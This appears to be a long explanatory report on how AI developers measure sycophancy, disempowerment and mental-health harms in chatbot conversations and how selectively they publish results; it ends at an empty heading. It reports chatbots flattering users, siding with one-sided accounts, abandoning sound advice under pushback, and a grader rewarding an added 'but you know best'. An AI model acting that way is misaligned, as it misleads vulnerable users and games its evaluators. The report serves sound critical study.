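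Developers often train with a preference model rather than on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The model learns to predict which of several replies people would prefer, then scores new replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew, so the preference model didn't make the problem much worse but offered no real protection against it.

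The model that graded the replies was unreliable. It sometimes gave identical advice different ratings because one reply added "but you know best". If a company used that grader to train Claude, Claude might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. A real increase would be a good reason to act early. But as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, users may have complained less about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated sample even if they were no more common in use. The rate also rose within the high-risk topics, so a changing mix of topics can't be the whole explanation. The people who leave ratings may also have changed.

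### What transcripts cannot show

Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship, replies "perfect", and closes the window. She may never send it, or she may send it and either feel relieved or regret it for years. The transcript is the same in each case, so h₁ can't be determined from it. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it.

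The transcript doesn't show h₀ either. Without Claude, she might have written a crueller message, or decided the next day to stay. A man who believes he is under surveillance might have found people on a forum who agreed with him, or he might have told his sister, who would have taken him to a doctor. Claude's contribution is small if he would have gone to the forum and large if he would have told his sister, and nothing he typed would show which he would have done.

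Some harm doesn't show in the text because the user doesn't notice it. People can gradually stop trusting their own judgement, or see their friends less, without mentioning it to an assistant. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. Many cases must be missing, but false alarms inflate the figures, so the true rate of harm visible in the text could still be lower than they report.

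Benefits also go unrecorded, because someone who phones a doctor at Claude's suggestion is unlikely to return and say so. Developers therefore can't tell from a count of visible harms whether people are better or worse off overall.

Misuse is also hard to judge from transcripts because they don't show what people intend. Tamkin and colleagues note that someone could spread a harmful project across several companies' models, so that each company sees only a harmless-looking part.

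### The OpenAI and MIT study

In work announced in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to fill some of these gaps by linking conversation logs to surveys and running a randomised trial.

For the survey part, Phang and colleagues compared two groups who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the model aloud in real time. "Power users" had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the others were a randomly chosen control group. Classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as seeking support or using pet names. This took about 36 million classifications, which may be the source of the announcement's "nearly 40 million interactions".

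Among roughly 6,000 mostly English-speaking power users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few of them showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide this group.

A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, but only about 400 respondents had held enough conversations in English to compare with their answers. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations. This is evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, but it can't show whether ChatGPT changed them. People who answer pop-up surveys also may not be typical users.

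The trial could test cause and effect because it assigned participants to conditions at random. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and paid $100 to those who finished. Each person was assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive or excessive use.

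The trial's most useful result for safeguards is that when researchers assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. The text users disclosed more about themselves. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, however, most of the emotional classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, probably because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A safety team that had only the logs could reasonably have concluded that voice makes people emotionally attached, and restricted it.

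Differences in well-being were small. After adjusting for time spent, the largest gap between voice and text was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, with users of the engaging voice less dependent. The adjustment makes even this gap uncertain, because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was therefore keener than most text users, and comparing them with a typical user of the engaging voice could make text look worse than it is.

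People who used ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. This result seems to make the strongest case for a safeguard, but the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT. Participants who had less social contact at the start used it slightly more, so part of the link may be that isolation led people to use ChatGPT more.

The trial had other limits:

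- No group went without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness might have come from the season or the holidays.
- Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results would look too favourable.
- The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, and so missed any change before that.
- Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Some of the people in the disempowerment study's attachment clusters talked to Claude for up to eight hours a day, and the trial provides almost no evidence about them.

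Phang and colleagues recommend that researchers and companies study the heaviest users more closely. Their results support that but don't show that persuading those users to spend less time with ChatGPT would help. A better test would be to recruit heavy users, ask a random half to take regular breaks, and compare the two groups a few months later.

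## Changing the model and testing whether it helped

In spring 2026, Anthropic trained two new models to agree less readily with users about their relationships, because its usage study had found that Claude gave in too easily on that subject. It reported that sycophancy in relationship advice fell by half. Half a year earlier, OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and it reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. To interpret these figures, readers need to know which conversations each company tested, which older model it used for comparison, and who graded the replies.

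### Why Anthropic began with relationships

For its personal guidance study, Anthropic used a classifier to select 37,657 of about 639,000 conversations. In these, people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. Anthropic excluded requests for facts or general opinions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

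Anthropic chose to work on relationships because of their volume. They made up 12% of the guidance conversations:

37,657 × 12% × 25% ≈ 1,130 sycophantic conversations

Relationship conversations made up a third of the roughly 3,390 sycophantic conversations in the sample. Spirituality would have needed to make up about 8% of all guidance conversations to produce as many, and it evidently made up less, since relationships produced the most. Excluding relationships, the sycophancy rate was about 7%.

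This way of choosing treats every sycophantic conversation as equally bad. Health and wellness had more than twice as many conversations as relationships, and people asked Claude about medication doses and the care of infants. A few overconfident answers to questions like these could do more harm than many about whether a text message sounded needy. Anthropic plans separate tests for health, legal, parenting and financial questions. Some users told Claude they were asking an AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so a safeguard that only recommends seeing one would do little for them.

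### How much pushback explains

Anthropic's researchers found common patterns in the relationship conversations. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

The researchers also found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has heard only one side of the story.

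Pushback is a plausible reason for Claude to give way, but it explains very little of the difference in sycophancy between relationships and other topics. Suppose pushback adds 9 percentage points to the sycophancy rate. Relationship conversations contain pushback 6 percentage points more often, so the extra pushback would raise their rate by only about half a point (6% of 9). The actual gap is about 18 points. Pushback may have a much stronger effect in arguments about a partner than on average, but the one-sided stories seem a likelier cause.

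The comparison is also partly circular. The classifier counts abandoning a position under challenge as sycophancy, and Claude can only do that if the user challenges it, so conversations with pushback have an extra way to fail. (The rates don't quite fit together either. With pushback in about 16% of conversations, 18% and 9% average out at about 10%, so Anthropic may have calculated them on a different subset from the overall 9%.)

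### Training on invented conversations

The researchers built artificial training scenarios from the ways people push back. For example, a man might describe an argument with his girlfriend, reject Claude's first answer, and then list ten more things she has done wrong. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. If one response called the girlfriend manipulative and the other pointed out that Claude had heard only his side, the second should get the better grade, and training would make replies like it more likely.

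Invented scenarios let a company train on a pattern from private conversations without copying them, and can cover the same situation in many variations. But Claude wrote the responses, graded them during training and graded the final test, so if it tends to mistake flattery for kindness, that fault could survive all three steps. Anthropic's staff did check a small number of grades by hand, on conversations that users had given them permission to read.

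### The stress test

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. It gave the new model part of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and had it write the next one. This technique is called prefilling. It makes the test harder than answering well from the start, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

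Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. The other new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also improved, and both were less sycophantic across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had switched its answer back and forth when the user disagreed. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

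Anthropic measured the 25% rate for relationships in ordinary conversations, but it measured the halving in conversations it had selected because they had gone wrong. The rate in ordinary use therefore may not have fallen to 12.5%. To find the new rate, Anthropic would have to repeat the original count on conversations with Opus 4.7.

Anthropic also says that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many things change between models and it had no comparison model trained without that data. It describes the improvement in other areas as the training generalising. That may be right, but an unrelated change that made Opus 4.7 less sycophantic would also have led to improvement in every area.

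### How much the result depends on the test

An earlier set of results shows how much the measured improvement can depend on the choice of test. After releasing Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic published the share of appropriate responses that several models gave in three tests about suicide and self-harm. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Fall in failures |
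|---|---|---|---|
| One message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 50% |
| A prepared conversation with many turns | 56% | 86% | 68% |
| Continuing a real conversation with an older Claude model | 36% | 91% | 86% |

The newer model did better on all three tests. A company that published only one of them could accurately report a fall of 50% or of 86%, depending on which it chose.

The results of the sycophancy tests were harder to reconcile. In one test, a Claude model played out worrying scenarios over dozens of exchanges and another model graded the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. In the other, the same three models continued older conversations and corrected course appropriately in only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of them, respectively. Some of these conversations may have needed little correction, because Anthropic had not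 limited the test to ones that had gone wrong, so the best achievable score is unclear.

Haiku did best because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which some users could find excessive. The company had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this explains that model's low score. So a developer can raise a model's score on a test like this by making it more contrary, which isn't always an improvement. Suppose a woman writes that her husband hits her and asks whether she should leave. A model that reminded her there are two sides to every story would be pushing back, but it would fail her badly. A good test of sycophancy therefore needs conversations where the user is right as well as ones where the user is wrong. User ratings can't settle whether more pushback is an improvement, because people tend to approve of the riskier conversations.

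### OpenAI's work on people in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 report covers three problems: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The company applied its five steps to each, with a detailed taxonomy that describes the warning signs and what good and bad replies look like.

OpenAI started its work on broader mental health problems with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and tend to be severe. It considered that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. The taxonomy separates ordinary, healthy use from emotional reliance, which is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

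OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At ChatGPT's size in mid-2025, 0.07% of users would be about half a million people a week. The user percentages can't be added together, or to the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning, because some people belong to more than one group.

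The main safeguard was an update on 3 October 2025 to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. In OpenAI's example of the new behaviour, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, suggests a short exercise to reduce panic, and encourages the person to contact a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. If someone says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the model now encourages them to value human company too.

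OpenAI also changed the product. It expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and sent some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, the company's plans for that autumn included sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models such as GPT-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers.

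The 170 or so clinicians who helped came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them also graded the updated model by comparing more than 1,800 responses from it and older models.

### Why OpenAI's improvement figures differ

The report gives three measurements of improvement for each problem. The percentages in brackets are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

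| | Production traffic | Offline evaluation, graded by a model | Responses graded by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | GPT-4o, an older model |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% fewer failures | failures fell from 73% to 8% (89% fewer) | 39% fewer (677 graded) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | from 23% to 9% (61% fewer) | 52% fewer (630 graded) |
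| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | from 50% to 3% (94% fewer) | 42% fewer (507 graded) |

For psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the offline evaluation fell by 65 percentage points, and failures in production traffic fell by 65 per cent. The numbers match by coincidence, and the offline improvement is much larger in relative terms.

The clinicians' figure is the lowest for all three problems. The different baseline can't easily explain this, because GPT-4o is older and weaker, which should have made the improvement look larger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor responses, the August version of GPT-5 would have given at most 75, and a further fall of 65% would leave about 26. The clinicians should therefore have found around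 74% fewer poor responses than from GPT-4o, but they found 39% fewer. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates may use different definitions.

Disagreement among the clinicians probably accounts for some of the gap. Two clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. Agreement would fall in that range if each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random. Such mistakes would mark some good responses as bad and hide part of a real improvement. For example, if the true share of bad responses fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, these clinicians would mark 43% as bad before the update and 22% after it, a drop of about half.

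OpenAI calls this level of agreement "fair". How good it is depends on how often the clinicians marked a response as undesirable. If they marked half of the responses that way, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they marked only a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be below 0.3.

Another likely reason is that the other two measurements use OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, set out in taxonomies that also guided the training. A model can learn to meet a written standard more completely than it learns to satisfy a psychiatrist. The clinicians' result is therefore the most independent of the three, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and they had helped to shape the standard.

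The offline evaluation can also exaggerate a new model's advantage over an old one. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the update. If two models each fail on 10% of difficult conversations, but on different ones, a test built from the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 100%, even though they fail equally often overall. The jump from 27% to 92% is too large to dismiss, but some of it could come from how OpenAI chose the test cases.

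Measuring production traffic avoids this problem because nobody picks the conversations for being difficult for one model. But OpenAI published the percentage fall without the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, so people with signs of psychosis could still be getting one bad response in 14 or one in about 140. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI says it observed the fall as it introduced both the improved model and other safeguards, so even a correct figure wouldn't show how much of the fall was due to retraining.

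An update can also make other things worse. In the same addendum, OpenAI reported that the October model answered 44% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, down from 46%, and gave false answers to 52%, up from 49%. These changes are small and may have nothing to do with the mental health training, but a company should check for such changes before calling an update an improvement.

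### What happened in later models

OpenAI has kept testing for the same three problems and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Part of the October improvement disappeared quickly. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published about six weeks after the October update, reports that the new default model failed 11.7% of the mental health test, compared with 5.6% for the October model. Failures on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. Both rates were still far below those of the August model.

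The same results suggest that a safeguard, such as sending people to another model, can become harmful when another part of the product improves. GPT-5-thinking passed 47% of the mental health test, compared with 25% for the August default model, so moving people to it in September was reasonable. But the October default passed 94%. Judging by this test, anyone whom OpenAI still moved from it to GPT-5-thinking would have been worse off.

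The scores of old models also change from one card to the next. The August version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance in the October 2025 card and 69% in the November card. The October version also scored slightly higher in November, so the calculated fall in failures between the two versions stayed at about 95%. Comparisons within one card are therefore safer than comparisons between cards.

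In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. A model plays a difficult user and adapts to each reply, and the score is the share of all the tested model's messages that follow OpenAI's policy. Older tests judged only the final response in a fixed conversation. The change makes sense because, as OpenAI had acknowledged, safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

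Readers can easily misread the self-harm scores, which come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Card | Score for GPT-5.3 Instant | Score for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 91.1% | the same model |
| May 2026 | 92.4% | GPT-5.5 Instant, 91.3% |
| August 2026 | 81.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.1% |

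In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scores well ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant but behind the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 96.7%. These differences don't show up in the scores of each newest model over five months, which were 91.1%, 91.3% and 90.1%. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and test conversations change over time, and that an old model's score may come from a later version of that model.

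The drop from 96.7% to 90.1% means the share of messages breaking the self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. It had reported similar disagreements in March and May, and says it will investigate them.

The test on real users may have been too small. In November 2025, OpenAI explained that its A/B tests, in which some users get a new model while others keep the old one, had wide error margins because bad responses in sensitive situations are rare. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, and that 5% of them get a bad response from the old model and 15% from the new one. In a test with 10,000 users on each model, about one person would get a bad response from the old model and two from the new one, a difference that could easily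 be due to chance. With a million users on each, the numbers would be 75 and 225. The 2026 cards report the online results in a sentence, without the number of users or a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect such a difference.

Readers should be similarly careful with the word "comparable", which OpenAI uses for differences that aren't statistically significant. For some tests in the May card, OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is based only on the conversations that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose a new model fails 12 conversations that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed. A split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time by chance, so it isn't significant by the usual 5% standard. If the test had 200 conversations, the new model's score would be 4 points lower, but OpenAI would still call the two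 models comparable. In the May card, the score for hateful content fell from 90% to 83%, and that change wasn't statistically significant.

In May 2026, OpenAI added another safeguard called safety summaries, which are short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% in difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases about harming others. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the October 2025 figures, which measure the fall in bad responses. A 50% increase could mean going from 40% safe to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters. The post doesn't give the starting level or a result from production traffic. OpenAI also checked for side effects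 and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. These tests were also deliberately difficult.

Anthropic's later results are also mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reports that the model generally performed as well as Opus 4.7 or better in areas including mental health. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai, the instructions that Claude receives before a conversation starts. Changing the prompt is much quicker than retraining, but products that other companies build on Claude have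 their own system prompts and wouldn't get the fix automatically. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on user well-being.

Developers do most of this testing themselves. Outsiders can run their own test for sycophancy, though, because Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its automated audit, as free software. Anthropic reported that its 4.5 models did better on Petri's sycophancy test than every other leading model at the time, and anyone can check a result like that on the models still available. Outsiders can't check the 65% fall that OpenAI measured in production traffic, because they don't have access to that traffic.

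### A more convincing test

The most direct test of whether Anthropic's invented relationship conversations worked would be to train two copies of a model, one with those conversations and one without, and keep everything else the same. Repeating all of the training would be very expensive, but the company could repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model. Any difference between the copies beyond the normal variation between training runs would then come from the conversations.

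The developer should test both copies on held-out conversations, kept away from everyone who works on the training. It should choose these at random from user traffic on the relevant topic, without looking at which model failed on them. If it needs more difficult cases, it could add equal numbers of failures from the old and new models. The sample should also include conversations in which the model should agree with the user. At least some of the replies should be graded by people who don't know which model wrote them.

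A staged rollout would test the change in real use. The company would give the new model to a random tenth of its users for a few weeks while the others kept the old one. News events, school holidays and changes in who uses the product would affect both groups alike, whereas they could distort a comparison between August and October. Both groups must be large enough to include many of the rare conversations, and the company should decide beforehand how large a difference it needs to detect.

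The test should also count results by user rather than by message. Suppose a new model persuades many distressed people to phone someone, and they stop writing to it. Those who keep writing may be the people it helps least, so the share of messages that get a bad response could rise even though fewer people receive one. Counting everyone assigned to the new model, whether or not they kept writing, avoids this problem.

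A serious objection to such an experiment is that it withholds a safer model from some people in a crisis. If clinicians are confident that the new model is better, the company shouldn't delay it to get a clearer result. But clinicians often won't be that sure, as the disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol suggests, and companies rarely switch every user at once. Choosing at random who gets the update first would add little delay, and the company could stop the experiment early if one group did clearly worse.

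The definitions have to stay the same when comparing results before and after a change. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. It could keep improving its taxonomies but also save an unchanged copy of the old taxonomy and grader, and run both versions on each new sample. If the old version showed a fall of 60% and the new one a fall of 20%, readers would know that much of the apparent progress depended on the definition.

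Even a perfect comparison of replies would not show whether anyone was better off. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends, family or professionals, and the transcripts can't show how much difference Claude made. Anthropic suggests following up with people through Anthropic Interviewer, its AI-run interview tool. It could interview users from both groups of a staged rollout a month later and ask whether they had acted on the advice, whether they regretted it, and whether they were still speaking to the person they had asked about.

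## Judging what a developer publishes and what it leaves out

Developers control every step when they study their own products, so a company could run a careful staged rollout, interview users from both groups a month later, and then decide not to publish what it learned. Developers also gain if the results are reassuring, and the financial stakes can be very high. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October 2026 Anthropic was pitching investors on one of the largest share offerings in history.

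This conflict of interest can matter even when every published number is accurate. Suppose an update to an assistant has no effect, and analysts test it on 20 unrelated measures. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the company published only that measure, the figure would be accurate, but readers could wrongly conclude that the update worked.

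### Signs of selective publication

Outsiders rarely hear about unpublished studies, so they have to rely on indirect signs. A measure may appear in one publication and be missing from the next, or a methods section may describe more measurements than the results cover. Sometimes an obvious question has no public answer. For example, neither of Google's two large 2026 studies of Gemini estimates how many users are in distress. Google may never have counted them, or it may have counted them and not published the result. It is better to disclose a gap, as Anthropic did in its 2026 pilot when it said it had withheld one facet's results.

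A company can make a problem look rarer by defining it narrowly. Sharma and colleagues' rate of potential reality distortion is about 0.08% if only severe cases count, 0.5% if moderate ones are included, and 2% if mild ones are too. They published all three figures, but a company that wanted a small number could have published only the first. A reader can test a definition by looking for cases just outside it.

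OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They said that the people most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation included those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. Both figures could be right, because people can be prone to delusions without showing signs of psychosis or mania. But the 0.07% is a poor guide to how many people an overly agreeable assistant could harm.

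A single prevalence figure doesn't show whether a problem is growing or shrinking. A prevalence of 0.15% could follow a fall from 0.30% or a rise from 0.05%. Even if the share stays the same, the number of people affected can grow, since 0.15% of 400 million users is 600,000 people and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. When a company gives an earlier figure for comparison, it has usually chosen the date, and starting from an unusually bad month will make more typical months look like progress.

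Readers can test whether a developer has published enough data to check a claim by trying to recalculate the headline figure. They can recalculate Anthropic's 2.9%, because its appendix gives the sample size, but not the 65% fall in bad replies that OpenAI reported without a starting rate.

Some statistics have more than one of these problems. In October 2026, at least eight American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI responded that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

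Both figures may be right, but they provide little evidence about the alleged harm. A girl who asks about homework on Monday and about self-harm on Tuesday still counts among the nine in ten. If 950 of 1,000 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 50 spend 100 minutes, the average is only 14.5 minutes. OpenAI's Signals data leave out users who gave an age under 18, so outsiders can't use them to look for such heavy users.

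### The critics

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and once led its product safety team. In an October 2025 New York Times essay (also published in DT Next as *Moral hazard*), he asked the company to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on other kinds of safety data.

Adler's complaint was partly about timing. On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. OpenAI published its figures on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance 13 days later, but gave no earlier figures to show whether these problems had become more or less common. Adler asked what the public could do "other than take the AI companies at their word", as GMX reported.

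OpenAI did compare the replies of its August and October models, so the newsletter Deepfake Watch seems too harsh in calling statistics without this history "corporate theater". But Adler's narrower point is right, because a comparison of replies can't show whether fewer users are in distress, and OpenAI could probably have run the same classifiers on stored conversations from earlier months. Its later system cards don't provide that history either, since they mostly score models on prepared tests.

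Adler had also warned more generally on his blog that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu quotes this warning in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and observes that the subtitle of OpenAI's October post announced the 65–80% improvement.

Some evidence also comes from inside OpenAI. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported, based on four anonymous sources, that at least two people had left the economic research team partly because they saw OpenAI as retreating from publishing unfavourable work. Gizmodo's account gives data on the jobs AI might replace as an example. One of the two who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company.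 He declined to comment to WIRED.

Cunningham is the second author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, so the allegation concerns the team behind OpenAI's best-known usage study. The allegation doesn't show that anything in that study is wrong. The reported dispute was about economics, and no source describes a suppressed study of suicide or psychosis.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded to the concerns in a memo to staff, arguing that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. OpenAI also said it had hired a chief economist and broadened the team's research to include AI's benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's summary of the WIRED article.

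Kwon's position is reasonable for a company that can fix the problems it finds, but it could distort the public record. If a company tends to publish a problem only once it has a solution, readers will mostly see problems that are getting better. OpenAI published its estimates of distress with an improved model, and Anthropic published its sycophancy rates with results from newer models that did better. This may be a coincidence, or it may be sensible to wait for a fix, but readers don't know which problems haven't been published yet.

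### The case for the developers

Developers do publish unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, and OpenAI has published system cards showing that a new model did worse than the old one on self-harm. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also reported that, in their trial, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier.

A company that publishes such a result may not act on it. According to a New York Times investigation reposted by the MIT Media Lab, safety researchers drew on that study to suggest nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company didn't act on the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. There were fair reasons to doubt the study, but a break reminder is easy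 to add and withdraw, so it arguably needed less evidence than a major change to the model.

Criticism can also discourage companies from publishing. After OpenAI published its estimates, City AM, a London newspaper, converted the 0.07% into roughly 560,000 people a week and warned that the company's own definitions might understate the problem. Both points were fair, but a competitor that had counted nothing, or published nothing, avoided that coverage. Lawyers may also worry that an estimate of harm will become evidence that the company knew about it. If journalists and regulators treat a published problem as worse than an unmeasured one, companies will measure less. It would be fairer to ask every large developer for the same figures and to treat a refusal as a bad sign.

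Developers have a better reason to withhold a filter's exact instructions or the level at which it flags a conversation, because people could use these details to evade it. This reason applies much less to error rates. Knowing, for example, that a classifier finds 80% of people who show signs of suicidal planning wouldn't help anyone misuse ChatGPT, but it would help readers interpret the 0.15% figure.

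Developers have published some unwelcome findings, so they don't release only good news. But those publications are much weaker evidence that developers aren't selective about what they release. A company that has published three embarrassing findings may have had three or thirty, and readers can't tell which without a list of the studies it began. The disempowerment study is the best evidence against selective publication, because Anthropic published it without having a new model that had solved the problem. It also shows that at least some researchers there can publish work that makes the product look bad. That is a good reason to trust the company somewhat more, but a change of management could end that freedom.

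### Taking some of the choices away

Medical researchers often register a trial before running it, so that others can see if the results never appear or the main measure changes. A developer could do something similar. For example, it could commit in January to estimating the share of weekly adult users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, name the classifier and sample size, and promise to publish the result within 60 days, whatever it is.

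Registration would need two adjustments for usage studies. Anthropic keeps its sampling dates secret until afterwards so that attackers can't plant conversations, and a company that announced its dates could also be tempted to behave unusually well during that week. A company could instead give the dates to an outside body and reveal them later. Exploratory work with Clio starts without a fixed question, so analysts could look for patterns in half of a sample, write down a definition, and count cases only in the other half.

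Measuring on a fixed schedule, as Adler proposed, would stop a company from choosing a convenient moment. A large sample can track even rare cases. In a random sample of a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people, and a change of more than about 7% in that number between two such samples would be unlikely to arise by chance. The method would have to stay the same each time, but staff may start training the model to satisfy a fixed measure of its replies, so outsiders should occasionally test the replies in another way.

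OpenAI already has much of what it would need to publish data on distress and bad replies. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides aggregate usage data that anyone can download, share and adapt with attribution, and a data dictionary that explains the methodology. OpenAI has also released its topic classifiers' prompts. But Signals covers adoption, work use and personal use. The company could add a few rows on these other topics, with the same minimum group sizes. Where a prompt really would help people evade a safeguard, OpenAI could publish the classifier's definition and error rates and show the prompt only to auditors.

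### What California requires

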